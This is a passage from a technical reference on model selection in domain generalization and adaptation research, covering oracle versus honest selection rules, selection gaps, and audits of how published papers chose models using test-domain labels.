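Balanced validation recovers 9.4 of IRM's 15.7-point gap and all of ERM's without any test labels, so training-domain validation was indeed failing to select better models. For CORAL and C-DANN, which align features across domains, it does better than the oracle. That is possible because Li and colleagues check their models on the balanced set at intervals during training, while DomainBed's oracle is limited to final checkpoints.

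IRM's lead over ERM is 0.5 points with training-domain validation, 3.2 with balanced validation and 9.9 under the oracle. So about a third of the oracle lead remains under honest selection with a better rule. That third is uncertain, because IRM's score in the reversed domain has a standard error of 5.2 points (40.1 ± 5.2%), or about 1.7 points in the average. But IRM also leads on two other datasets, by 5.0 points on DSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes, and by 2.4 on a task built from photographs of celebrities, in which wearing a hat is a misleading clue to whether the person has a beard. V-REx's lead over ERM on Colored MNIST is larger, at 6.9 points.

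Balancing the training data as well removes IRM's advantage. ERM then reaches 71.2%, the highest score in the table, and IRM trails it by 1.7 points. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the balanced data no longer contain much of the correlation that IRM is designed to counter. On this dataset, a researcher who can identify the shortcut well enough to choose a good IRM model can also remove it from the training data, and then doesn't need IRM.

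Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hold whoever proposes an algorithm responsible for its selection rule and the assumption behind that rule. By this standard, IRM is incomplete without such a rule, however good its best networks are. They allow that incomplete algorithms can be useful stepping stones, and suggest studying them with oracle selection. They also see the higher oracle scores as a sign that better honest rules may exist.

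Li and colleagues' balanced validation is the kind of rule that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask for. It explicitly assumes that domains differ only in how some misleading feature relates to the label. The two groups disagree only about what to conclude from a large gap before anyone has found such a rule.

Whether better selection could put IRM ahead of ERM depends on the dataset. An oracle score is roughly the best that any selection rule could get from the same 20 configurations, apart from the checkpoint limit and sampling noise. On Colored MNIST, IRM's best networks are 11.7 points better than ERM's, so the pool contains better IRM models for a good rule to select. On the other six datasets, IRM's oracle average is 1.8 points below ERM's. No selection rule would have made IRM the better method there, because the pool did not contain better IRM models. Most of that deficit comes from DomainNet,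 but IRM is still 1.0 point behind on the remaining five.

A large gap by itself is also not evidence that a method is good. MMD's gap of 11.6 points on Colored MNIST came mostly from a network that seems to have been predicting at chance. To support a claim that a method works and only lacks a selector, a researcher needs an oracle score higher than the baseline's oracle score and evidence that the oracle-selected model does what the method was designed to make it do. IRM meets both conditions on Colored MNIST.

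Even for simple test problems, a claim that a method beats ERM needs to include the selection rule. Galstyan (2022) writes in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* that most commonly used methods outperform ERM on toy problems such as Colored MNIST. In DomainBed's preprint, all nine algorithms, including ERM, score between 51.5% and 52.0% on that dataset under training-domain validation. Under oracle selection, IRM, MMD, C-DANN and a method that gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors beat ERM by 2.7 to 11.7 points, and the other four score slightly below it.

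Balanced validation depends on its assumption. On PACS and Office-Home, where the domains differ in visual style, the full method of Li and colleagues scored 84.8% and 65.7%, slightly below ERM's 85.5% and 66.5%. They report the separate effect of balanced validation on three datasets, all with the same design as Colored MNIST, in which a shortcut is right 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. Their results do not show how well the rule would work with weaker or differently structured shortcuts, or when a user doesn't know whether there is a shortcut.

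### A selection rule tested on untouched datasets

*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* reports a study that chose a new selection rule before testing it on new data. The study tested whether leaving out whole training domains during validation, which resembles the real task more closely, picks better models than pooled training-domain validation. DomainBed had suggested that it doesn't. In the preprint, ERM averaged 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 67.0% with training-domain validation, although most of that difference comes from Colored MNIST.

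The researcher first used VLCS and Office-Home to design the rule. For each of the eight test domains in these datasets, they trained networks with the same 64 configurations and measured their test accuracy. Honest selection by pooled validation accuracy already came close to oracle selection, picking a configuration that scored on average 0.94 points below the best of the 64. Across the configurations, the rank correlation between pooled validation and test accuracy was 0.81 on VLCS and 0.94 on Office-Home.

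The formula for the selection gap predicts about the right size. The best configuration was between 2.8 and 9.5 points better than the median one, depending on the test domain. Multiplying that range by one minus the average correlation (1 − 0.87) gives a gap between 0.4 and 1.2 points. The formula does less well for validation by average accuracy on left-out domains. That criterion's correlation with test accuracy was nearly as high, at 0.82, which predicts a gap of at most 1.7 points, but the measured gap was 2.06. A criterion can separate good configurations from bad ones across the whole pool and still rank the few best ones wrongly, and selection depends only on those.

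The researcher therefore combined the two criteria:

1. Rank the 64 configurations by pooled validation accuracy and keep the best 16.
2. For each of the 16, train with one training domain left out at a time and measure accuracy on the domain left out.
3. Choose the configuration with the highest average accuracy minus the standard deviation across the left-out domains.

The third step favours configurations with consistent scores. One that scores 66%, 68% and 70% on three left-out domains gets 68 − 1.6 = 66.4, while one that scores 60%, 70% and 80% gets 70 − 8.2 = 61.8, despite its higher average.

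After freezing the rule, the researcher applied it to two datasets that had not been used to design it, Terra Incognita and SVIRO, a dataset of car interiors with ten domains. The score was balanced accuracy, which is the share of images the model gets right in each class, averaged over classes.

| Dataset | Test domains | Frozen rule minus pooled validation | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
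| Terra Incognita | 4 | +0.444 points | 2 | 2 |
| SVIRO | 10 | −0.251 points | 3 | 7 |
| Equal weight to each dataset | 14 | +0.097 points | 5 | 9 |

The 95% interval for the combined effect runs from −0.685 to +0.960 points, so the data are compatible with a small loss or a gain of up to about a point. The effect varied widely between domains, from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 on one car model. In all 14 cases the rule chose a configuration that scored better on the left-out training domains than the one chosen by pooled validation, but accuracy on the test domain improved in only five.

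This result suggests that a more realistic honest rule may not easily recover the points gained through oracle selection. In DomainBed, oracle selection added 5.5 points to ERM on Terra Incognita, while the frozen rule added less than half a point there. The figures are only loosely comparable, because the later study used a smaller network (ResNet-18), trained it for only 200 steps and scored balanced accuracy. It also measured test accuracy only for the configurations that the two rules chose on the confirmation datasets, so we don't know how large the oracle's advantage would be among all of that study's candidates.

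After the confirmation, the researcher compared pooled validation with nine variants of the rule on all four datasets. None met the study's criteria for further testing, which included an average gain of at least 0.1 points and more wins than losses. In another check, the researcher chose a variant by its results on three datasets and scored it on the fourth. On average, this did 0.425 points worse than pooled validation, mostly because of a 1.9-point loss on VLCS. The researcher kept pooled validation.

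Training noise makes small gains from a selection rule hard to establish. When the researcher retrained the same configuration on Terra Incognita with different random seeds, its test accuracy typically had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. In 11 of the 14 confirmation tasks, the frozen rule's choice beat pooled validation's choice under some of the five seeds and lost under others.

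## Limits that make an oracle result usable

Measuring a selection gap requires an oracle score, so even researchers who reject oracle selection have a reason to compute one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that researchers who do so should label the results as oracle results and state a policy that limits access to the test domain. Without such limits, a researcher could train on the labelled test data.

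Labeling a score as oracle-selected helps most when the paper also reports, beside it, the score from a model chosen without test-domain data. *HAROOD* uses training-domain validation as its main protocol, adds oracle selection, and warns that the oracle is not a valid way to benchmark. *Moment Alignment* gives oracle scores in its main results and the non-oracle scores in an appendix, so a reader who stops at the main results learns how the researchers chose the models but not how much oracle selection affected the scores.

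### What twenty queries allow

DomainBed's oracle compares only the final checkpoints of 20 configurations per algorithm, which limits how much a researcher can learn from the test labels. Picking one of 20 candidates reveals at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, of information about those labels. If the oracle could also pick among 25 checkpoints per run, it would have 500 candidates and the maximum would be 9 bits. Training on 2,000 labelled images with two balanced classes could reveal up to 2,000 bits. The restriction therefore prevents a researcher from fitting the model to individual test images, but a few bits can still change test accuracy a lot. On Colored MNIST, one bit is enough to choose between a network that relies on colour and one that relies on shape, and their accuracy in the test environment differs by 65 points.

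With these limits, the oracle score is not a strict upper bound on what the algorithm can do. A better configuration may lie outside the 20, and a better checkpoint may come before the last, so a researcher with a larger budget could beat the score using the same algorithm and data.

Oracle scores from papers with different budgets are not comparable either. *Moment Alignment* tried 5 settings per algorithm, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* used 10 for its leaderboards. The table applies the earlier normal model to a method whose test accuracy has a spread of 4 points across settings and a correlation of 0.5 with validation accuracy.

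| Settings tried | Oracle score above the average setting | Honest score above the average setting | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Under oracle selection, a method tuned over 100 settings would score more than 5 points higher than an identical method tuned over 5. Honest scores also rise with the number of settings, but only half as fast in this example.

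### Adding noise to the reported accuracy

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest borrowing from differential privacy instead of counting queries. Differential privacy is a set of techniques for publishing statistics about a dataset while revealing little about any single record. The benchmark would add random noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero to each accuracy before showing it to the researcher. Dwork and colleagues used such noise to let analysts reuse held-out data safely.

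The noise hides small differences between candidates, including those due to luck on particular images. It does much less against the information effect, which comes from large differences. In the normal model, it acts like extra sampling error. With 20 candidates and a spread of 4 points, the chosen candidate's real advantage is 7.5 points without noise, 7.2 with a noise standard deviation of 1 point and 5.3 with one of 4 points. (The calculation treats the noise as normal.)

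A researcher could also query the same model many times and average out the noise, so a noisy oracle still needs either a cap on queries or noise that grows with the number of queries. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz capped queries in their experiments.

### One choice for several test domains

A configuration that suits one test domain may not suit another. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* therefore recommends restricting the oracle by scoring each trained model on several test domains. The paper argues that this is also closer to actual use, because a user wants one model that works in many places, while DomainBed allows different hyperparameters for each test domain.

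The researchers tested the idea on DomainNet and NICO++, which have six domains each. NICO++ is a collection of photographs whose domains are settings such as grass, water or dim light. They split each dataset's domains into two groups of three, then trained on one group and tested on the other. They define leakage as the selection gap between the oracle and training-domain validation, which doesn't use test data. They used the oracle to choose a configuration for one, two or three test domains at a time, and averaged each domain's accuracy over all the combinations that included it.

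| Test domains | Honest accuracy | Gap, one domain | Gap, two domains | Gap, three domains | Reduction from one to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 39.94 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 35% |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 41.64 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 38% |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 74.28 | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 42% |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 76.71 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 79% |

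If the oracle picks by average accuracy, the gap can't grow. No shared configuration can do better in any domain than that domain's best configuration, so the best shared average can't exceed the average of the separate bests. The experiment measures how large the drop is.

The last group in the table shows the conflict. When the oracle chose separately for each domain, accuracy was 79.44% on autumn, 79.58% on rock and 72.58% on dim. The configuration with the best average over all three had the same accuracy on autumn and rock but only 71.42% on dim, lower than the 71.94% of the model picked by training-domain validation.

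Some of these numbers are too small to support much. The 38% reduction in the second DomainNet group is 0.03 points. The oracle score may also be inflated by chance, because the same test images are used to select the model and to score it. An average NICO++ domain has about 14,800 images, and an accuracy of 75% on that many has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The gaps were published without standard errors.

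Adding test domains also can't remove the part of the gap that comes from a shortcut that fails in all of them. It removes only the part that comes from tuning to one domain's peculiarities. Suppose researchers added two test environments to Colored MNIST, with colour disagreeing with the label 80% of the time in one and 95% in the other. The oracle would still prefer a network that follows shape in all three test environments, and training-domain validation would still choose one that follows colour, so the gap would remain about as large.

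The group then reran ten algorithms under a new protocol and compared the rankings with earlier results. With one type of network, Fishr fell from third, ahead of ERM, to eighth, slightly behind it. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps, ranked first both times. The changes in ranking can't be attributed to the extra test domains alone, because the new protocol also started the networks from weights learned without ImageNet's labels. PACS, VLCS and Office-Home have only four domains each, so the group still tested on one domain at a time for those datasets.

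### Datasets that leave the oracle less room

In *NICO++*, which introduced the dataset, Zhang, He and colleagues link the size of the oracle's gain to unstable test accuracy. If accuracy jumps between epochs and random seeds, a researcher who sees test labels can pick the best epoch or seed and report a noticeable improvement without changing the algorithm. They measured this gain for 16 methods on five datasets. The table shows it in points for five of the methods.

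| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | DomainNet | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.66 | 3.59 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| IRM | 4.14 | 5.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GroupDRO | 2.09 | 4.93 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| SWAD | 1.61 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| EoA | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Oracle selection makes comparisons unfair because it helps some methods more than others. On VLCS, it would improve IRM's standing against ERM by 2.2 points and worsen SWAD's by 3.0. EoA, like SWAD, averages weights during training, which smooths out jumps in accuracy between epochs, so selecting on test labels gains little. On PACS, the standard deviation of EoA's accuracy over the last ten epochs was 0.11 points, against 0.96 for ERM.

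On NICO++, the improvement was below 0.4 points for 14 of the 16 methods. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to low concept shift, meaning that the relation between images and labels differs little from one domain to another. They measured it at 0.19 for NICO++ and between 0.45 and 0.61 for the five comparison datasets. They argue that conflicting relations make training unstable and weaken the link between validation and test accuracy.

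It is less clear whether the gap is smaller on NICO++ than on DomainNet. The Tsinghua experiment with several test domains, which shares some researchers with the NICO++ paper, found an average single-domain gap of about 0.9 points on NICO++ and 0.4 on DomainNet. Zhang and colleagues report 0.39 and 0.46 for ERM. The two studies trained on different numbers of domains, which may explain the disagreement, but it suggests that a small gap is not a fixed property of a dataset. NICO++ is also a poor test of methods like IRM because it has low concept shift, and these methods were designed for shortcuts whose relation to the label changes.

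The ERM gaps on PACS and VLCS are much larger than DomainBed's 1.4 and 0.4 points, probably in part because DomainBed bans choosing checkpoints with test labels. If so, the ban removes most of the oracle's gain on VLCS, although the studies also differed in other ways.

### Tuning on a different dataset

Researchers can also limit oracle selection by using test labels freely on one dataset and reporting results on another. An early experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* used VLCS for tuning and PACS for the reported results. Each style in PACS is a test domain in one run and a training domain in the others, so the researchers reasoned that looking at any PACS result while tuning would compromise the whole evaluation.

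One paper chose its batch size, learning rate and penalty weight by average accuracy on the four held-out domains of VLCS. It then trained on PACS with the same settings, ten times per test domain, and picked checkpoints by validation accuracy. The published table strikes through the VLCS scores to mark them as tuned on test data.

| Method | VLCS, tuned on its test domains | PACS, settings from VLCS |
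|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 73.30 | 71.07 |
| IRM | 72.54 | 70.91 |
| Jigsaw (earlier method) | 72.71 | 71.11 |
| ERM | 71.56 | 70.60 |

V-REx led ERM by 1.7 points on VLCS and 0.5 on PACS. Its 0.6-point lead over Jigsaw on VLCS disappeared on PACS. Model selection probably explains part of the difference, but the datasets also differ, so V-REx might have had a smaller lead on PACS under any selection rule.

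The search covered two batch sizes, two learning rates and six penalty weights, so V-REx and IRM each had 24 combinations, while ERM, which has no penalty, had only four. The larger search would favour the penalty methods on VLCS even if the penalty did nothing useful, and it may have favoured them on PACS if the settings carried over.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that the validity of external tuning depends on how closely the datasets are related. VLCS domains are photographic collections, while PACS domains include sketches and cartoons, so the best penalty for one may be wrong for the other. A wrong penalty would lower the PACS score, not inflate it. External tuning therefore gives a realistic estimate of what a user with a similar labelled dataset could expect, but may understate what the algorithm could do with better settings.

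Researchers can also overfit to the dataset used for development. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, a selection rule based on left-out domains initially failed to beat pooled validation. After seeing the results, the researcher changed the rule to give less weight to the worst domain. The new version beat pooled validation by 0.31 points on PACS but was 0.41 points worse on product reviews. A paper that reported only PACS could have presented the reweighting as an improvement.

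### The oracle as a denominator

An oracle score can also be used to measure how good a selection rule is. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (Sukumar and Thayasiyam, 2026) uses one to audit test-time adaptation of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In test-time adaptation, a trained model adjusts its prediction for each test image without labels. The methods studied make 64 randomly cropped or flipped copies of an image, called views, keep those on which the model is most confident, and average the predictions. They measure confidence by entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one class.

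They looked at images where the averaged prediction was wrong although at least one view gave the right answer. Better selection could correct those errors. To avoid choosing the images and judging the rule on the same evidence, they split each image's views at random, used one half to decide whether the image qualified and scored the rules on the other half. Random selection was right on 17.17% of these images, entropy on 20.15%, and an oracle that picked views using the true label on 84.03%. The share of the available gain that entropy captured is

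(20.15 − 17.17) / (84.03 − 17.17) = 2.98 / 66.86 ≈ 4.5%.

The interval for the 2.98-point advantage runs from 1.28 to 4.72 points, so the share lies between about 2% and 7%. Saying only that entropy beats random selection, or only that it falls far short of the oracle, would be accurate but less informative.

This oracle is much stronger than one that chooses hyperparameters, because it uses each image's label to choose that image's views. It can pick a view that gives the right answer by accident, which no rule without labels could recognize. The 84% is therefore an upper bound that real rules probably can't approach, and the 4.5% makes entropy look worse than a comparison with the best achievable rule would.

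The same ratio works for choosing models. The numerator is the accuracy of the honest choice minus the average accuracy of all candidates, and the denominator is the oracle's accuracy minus the same average. In the normal model, these are ρ·*c*·*s* and *c*·*s*, so the ratio is ρ, the correlation between validation and test accuracy. Under this model, researchers can estimate how informative their selection rule is from three averages, with no further assumptions about the spread or number of candidates.

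Sukumar and Thayasiyam also propose a rule that favours views containing more of the image. It has two parameters, the weight given to image area and the number of views to keep. They chose these by cross-fitting, dividing the test images into five parts and scoring each part with the parameters that did best on the other four. The rule raised average accuracy on 15 datasets by 0.98 points over entropy, with gains on 14 of them.

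Cross-fitting scores every image without using that image's label to choose the parameters applied to it. Like any split of labelled test data, this removes the reuse effect but not the information effect. The rule's parameters therefore still come from oracle selection, while the baseline kept its published settings. Sukumar and Thayasiyam acknowledge this asymmetry and concede that part of the gain could come from the freedom to choose the number of views. Cross-fitting the baseline's number of views as well would show how much of it does.

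### Early stopping with the true labels

Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, offers an example of the disclosed use of an oracle for diagnosis. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) asks what happens when people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. It simulates this by training strong "student" language models on labels from weaker "supervisor" models. It measures success by the performance gap recovered, which is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's, divided by the accuracy of the same strong model trained on correct labels minus the supervisor's. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the model trained on correct labels 80%, the student recovers 50% of the gap.

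A strong student can learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes. In the experiments, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. To measure the damage, the researchers stopped training at the step with the highest accuracy on the true test labels. They call this cheating and say it "does not constitute a valid method". They also note that noisy evaluations may make the best accuracies slightly too high, which is the reuse effect.

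On language tasks, using the true labels to decide when to stop training recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than using the weak labels to decide, which is the legitimate alternative. For predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the gain over training to the end was about 5 points. These points are shares of the gap, so in the example above, 15 points would be 3 points of accuracy.

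The researchers then used the oracle to test whether a term they had added to the training objective, which lets the student confidently disagree with its supervisor, reduces the copying of mistakes. If it does, using true labels to decide when to stop training should help less. For large differences between student and supervisor, stopping with true labels beat stopping with weak labels by 15 points under ordinary training but only about 5 with the added term. The difference of gaps is therefore about −10 points, so scoring both methods with the oracle would have understated the new method's lead.

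Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, address the same problem by improving both the supervisor's labels and the training questions. They argue that only filtering out wrong labels can leave a set of questions too poor to teach the student hard problems. In tests with three families of language models on two mathematics benchmarks, they report recovering up to 100% of the gap on some models. Comparing such figures requires knowing each method's stopping rule, since in the 2023 experiments the choice between true and weak labels for stopping alone changed the result by 10 points.

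### A reporting template

A paper can make an oracle result usable by reporting both scores for the method and the baseline, along with the search budget used to get them. The table shows such a report for the invented comparison from the start of this reference. Its standard errors are also invented and represent variation across repetitions of the whole search.

| | New method | ERM baseline |
|---|---|---|
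| Distinct configurations tried | 20 | 20 |
| Training runs used for selection, per repetition | 20 | 20 |
| Checkpoints per run that the oracle compared | 1 (final) | 1 (final) |
| Images for oracle selection / for scoring | 20% / 80% of test domain | 20% / 80% of test domain |
| Honest rule | Training-domain validation | Training-domain validation |
| Average accuracy of all configurations | 60.0 | 60.0 |
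| Accuracy, honest selection | 62.0 ± 0.6 | 61.0 ± 0.4 |
| Accuracy, oracle selection | 70.0 ± 0.7 | 64.0 ± 0.4 |
| Selection gap | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Share of the available gain captured | 20% | 25% |

Three subtractions then give the comparison:

- The lead under honest selection is 62.0 − 61.0 = 1.0 point, with a standard error of about 0.7.
- The lead under oracle selection is 70.0 − 64.0 = 6.0 points, with a standard error of about 0.8.
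- The difference of gaps is 8.0 − 3.0 = 5.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.1.

These standard errors assume that the four scores vary independently. Because the honest and oracle scores come from the same trained networks, it is better to calculate the difference of gaps within each repetition and report how much it varies across repetitions. In this example, the paper could claim that its search contained better models than the baseline's, but not that a user without test labels would benefit, because the honest lead is within the noise.

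Equal numbers of configurations don't always mean equal budgets. ERM needs 20 distinct settings, because configurations that differ only in a penalty it lacks are duplicates. Leave-one-domain-out validation also takes more training per configuration, so *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* treats equal candidates and equal computation as separate comparisons. A paper should also report its search ranges and explain any change to them. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, for example, lowered the range of MMD's penalty because the training loss would not fall, which can be seen without test labels.

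Finally, researchers can release the validation and test accuracy of every configuration. To compare the paper with one that tried 5 configurations, a reader could then repeatedly draw 5 of the 20 at random, apply both selection rules to each draw and average the results. The two papers' oracle scores would then be based on the same number of trials.

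## Selection with target labels in domain adaptation and group-shift research

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the researcher trains on labelled data from a source domain and unlabelled data from the target domain, as the test domain is usually called in this field. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give the example of someone who has labelled photographs of animals and needs a model that recognizes animals in a collection of unlabelled drawings. The researcher can use the drawings for both training and model selection, so selection without target labels has more data to use than in domain generalization. Choosing a model by its accuracy on labelled drawings contradicts the setting, which allows no target labels, but this oracle selection became the norm in the field.

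### Why not train on the labels?

Some researchers adapted a model to most of the target data and held out a labelled part to choose among candidate models. You, Wang and colleagues (2019) object in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that anyone with target labels could train on them instead, which often gives a better model. Musgrave and colleagues make the same point.

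*A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods* (Salvador, Fatras and colleagues, 2022) answers part of the objection. Like *Moment Alignment*, it argues that users need some target labels anyway, to check a model before deploying it. In one of its datasets, 100 random target images may amount to fewer than two per class, and the user doesn't know which classes the target contains, so the images are hard to split into training and validation sets. This justifies using about 100 labels, but not the fully labelled target set behind most published results. A fair comparison would also need a baseline that trains on the same 100 images.

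You et al. are also suspicious of papers that use the same hyperparameters for every task in a dataset without explaining how they were chosen. The researchers may have tuned them with target labels on one task and reused them on the others, which a user with a single task cannot do. As a compromise, the organizers of VisDA, a public adaptation challenge, released a labelled validation set from a domain other than the source or target.

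Researchers can select a model without target labels by scoring, for example, how confident or well clustered its predictions on the target data are, or its error on source examples weighted to resemble that data.

### An audit of released code

Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 adaptation papers from seven major conferences between 2015 and 2021, and found official code for 35. The code in 30 of the 35 repositories selected models by accuracy on the full set of target labels (the full oracle). Two more used a subset of the labels, and one combined them with another score. None of the papers named the full oracle as its selection rule. Only 11 of the 35 named any rule, and the code matched the paper in only two of those. Six papers claimed to use a label-free rule, but the code for five of them used the oracle.

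This is undisclosed target tuning on a scale that nobody has documented for domain generalization. The released scripts may not be the ones that produced the published tables, and they may omit the hyperparameter search. Still, it is hard to see why five teams that had used a label-free rule would release code that uses oracle selection.

The group then reran algorithms from 20 papers, trying 100 random hyperparameter settings per algorithm and task. A common baseline is DANN, a 2016 method that trains features so that a second network cannot tell which domain an example came from. On Office31, a dataset of office objects, papers from 2021 had reported beating DANN by an average of 15.7 points on the task with the largest gap. In the rerun, the largest gap on any Office31 task was 5.6 points. Averaged over the six tasks, DANN scored 86.7% and the best algorithm, which combined DANN with another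 method, scored 88.7%.

Both sets of results use the oracle, so target labels don't explain why the lead shrank. Musgrave and colleagues suggest that earlier papers rarely reimplemented their baselines, leaving them poorly tuned. They also scored models on target images held back from both adaptation and selection, whereas papers usually report accuracy on the images they adapted to. Accuracy was 1.3 points lower on the held-back images for Office31 and 0.4 lower for Office-Home, so reusing images had a modest effect here.

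The information effect was much larger. On 11 tasks, the researchers recorded 1.36 million combinations of label-free score, source accuracy and target accuracy. None of the three label-free rules they tested correlated well with target accuracy, and one seemed to rank worse models above better ones. They conclude that the accuracy lost by selecting without target labels far exceeds the differences between algorithms.

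*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), a follow-up by the same researchers, compared more selection rules. Under oracle selection, the BNM algorithm beat the unadapted model on all 12 tasks built from DomainNet, by 9.2 points on average. Even with the best label-free rules, adaptation algorithms in many cases did worse than the unadapted model.

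### Partial adaptation and test-time adaptation

Salvador and colleagues studied partial domain adaptation, in which the target contains only some of the source classes. They first looked at how six published methods selected models. Five picked checkpoints by target accuracy, and the sixth reported the final checkpoint but tuned hyperparameters by target accuracy.

They reimplemented these methods and an unadapted baseline with one network architecture, and applied seven selection rules to each on Office-Home and VisDA. Selecting models without target labels lowered accuracy by up to 30 points. For one method on VisDA, oracle selection gave 67.7%, the best label-free rule gave 65.6% and the worst gave 51.1%. A user would not know in advance which rule was best. Of the 49 pairs of method and rule, only one performed well on both datasets.

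Selecting a model without target labels sometimes gave much worse results than a bad hyperparameter would. On one VisDA task, a rule that favors tightly clustered predictions picked a model with 0.83% accuracy. Musgrave and colleagues point out that this rule gives a high score to a model that maps every target image to one cluster, which may have happened here.

Choosing models by their accuracy on 100 random target images lowered final accuracy by only about 1 point compared with using all the target labels, but one labelled image per class was far too few. Even with oracle selection, accuracy on the same task varied between random seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 8.4 points.

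Test-time adaptation has the same problem. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that performance depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of passes over the test data. It recommends choosing both on held-out images from ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, and keeping the same settings when testing on other datasets.

*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) compares several ways of tuning without target labels and finds a failure mode for each. Label-free selection matched the oracle for only one method, AdaContrast, which adapted less well over long sequences of test data. Selecting with a tiny set of labelled test samples worked better than selecting with any of the label-free scores.

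### Eleven medical transfers

*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical images, is the one that best separates adaptation from selection. It tested eleven transfers between domains, with five between collections of brain MRI scans, four between collections of chest X-rays and two between types of retinal image. Every task was to decide whether a disease was present. The study used eight general adaptation algorithms plus one designed for brain scans and one for chest X-rays, so it compared nine algorithms on the brain scans.

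The researchers ran each algorithm at three adaptation strengths and saved 50 checkpoints per run, giving 150 candidates per algorithm and 1,350 for each brain-scan transfer. They applied 13 label-free selection rules to these candidates, both within each algorithm and across all algorithms pooled together. Oracle selection used target labels to choose from the same candidates. All scores are balanced accuracy.

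In the transfer from ADNI-1 to ADNI-2, two collections of scans from an Alzheimer's research project, the oracle's choice from the full pool reached 93.2%, compared with 88.2% without adaptation. The best label-free rule for the pool, DEV-N, picked a model with 85.7%. The 88.2% is also an oracle score, because the researchers used target labels to choose the unadapted model's checkpoint. Comparing it with DEV-N's 85.7% therefore doesn't show whether adaptation helps, and a fair comparison would use the same selection rule for both models.

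| Selection rule | No adaptation | AD2A, the brain-scan algorithm | All nine algorithms pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 88.2 | 92.1 | 93.2 |
| DEV-N | 80.9 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Source-Risk | 81.2 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| InfoMax | 84.2 | 86.3 | 83.2 |
| TransScore | 85.2 | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Entropy | 60.9 | 56.9 | 50.0 |
| Average of all 13 label-free rules | 79.5 | 80.8 | 78.4 |

How much of the 5.0-point gain remains depends on the selection rule. With DEV-N, the selection gap is 7.5 points for the pool and 7.3 for the unadapted model, so the pool still leads by 4.8 points. With InfoMax, the gaps are 10.0 and 4.0, so the pool trails by 1.0 point. The pool beats the unadapted model under five of the 13 rules and loses under eight, and on average it is 1.2 points worse. Even if each used its best rule, the pool would lead by only 0.5 points (85.7% against 85.2%).

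A team that had committed to AD2A beforehand would have done better. AD2A beat the unadapted model under 11 of the 13 rules. Its median lead was 2.6 points, compared with 3.9 under the oracle. Choosing AD2A because of this table would be oracle selection, but a team could reasonably have picked it in advance because it was designed for brain scans. In the transfer from ADNI-1 to ADNI-3, however, AD2A beat the unadapted model under only seven of the 13 rules.

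These differences are imprecise. DEV-N's score for the unadapted model, for example, has a standard deviation of 5.8 points across repetitions.

The oracle scores are also partly luck. Xiong and colleagues split the target data into training and validation parts, and the oracle both chose and scored models on the validation patients. The brain-scan validation part had only around 100 patients, so an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the effect of reusing them is probably large. Part of the gap between 93.2% and the scores of models chosen without target labels is therefore accuracy that no selection rule could achieve on new patients.

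#### All eleven transfers

Averaged over the eleven transfers, the oracle's choice from the full pool scored 84.5% and the best label-free rule's choice 78.2%. The reported average gap was 6.4 points, ranging from 1.7 for one pair of X-ray collections to 10.6 for a transfer to children's X-rays. With three other network architectures, the gap on that last transfer was between 6.1 and 8.3 points. The best rule was chosen separately for each transfer using target labels, so a user who has to commit to one rule should expect a larger gap.

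Like Li and colleagues in the dispute over IRM, Xiong and colleagues mostly blame selection rather than the algorithms. They found that no rule ranked checkpoints reliably. On one retinal transfer, the same rule's rank correlation with target accuracy was 0.88 for one algorithm and −0.42 for another.

Comparing checkpoints from different algorithms was even harder. In the transfer from ADNI-1 to ADNI-2, Source-Risk, which scores a model by its error on held-out source data, had a correlation of 0.57 within one algorithm but −0.04 across all nine. The researchers kept only the ten checkpoints per algorithm that Source-Risk scored highest, which may explain some of the drop, because narrowing the range of scores lowers any correlation. This comparison is still the relevant one for someone choosing among the top candidates.

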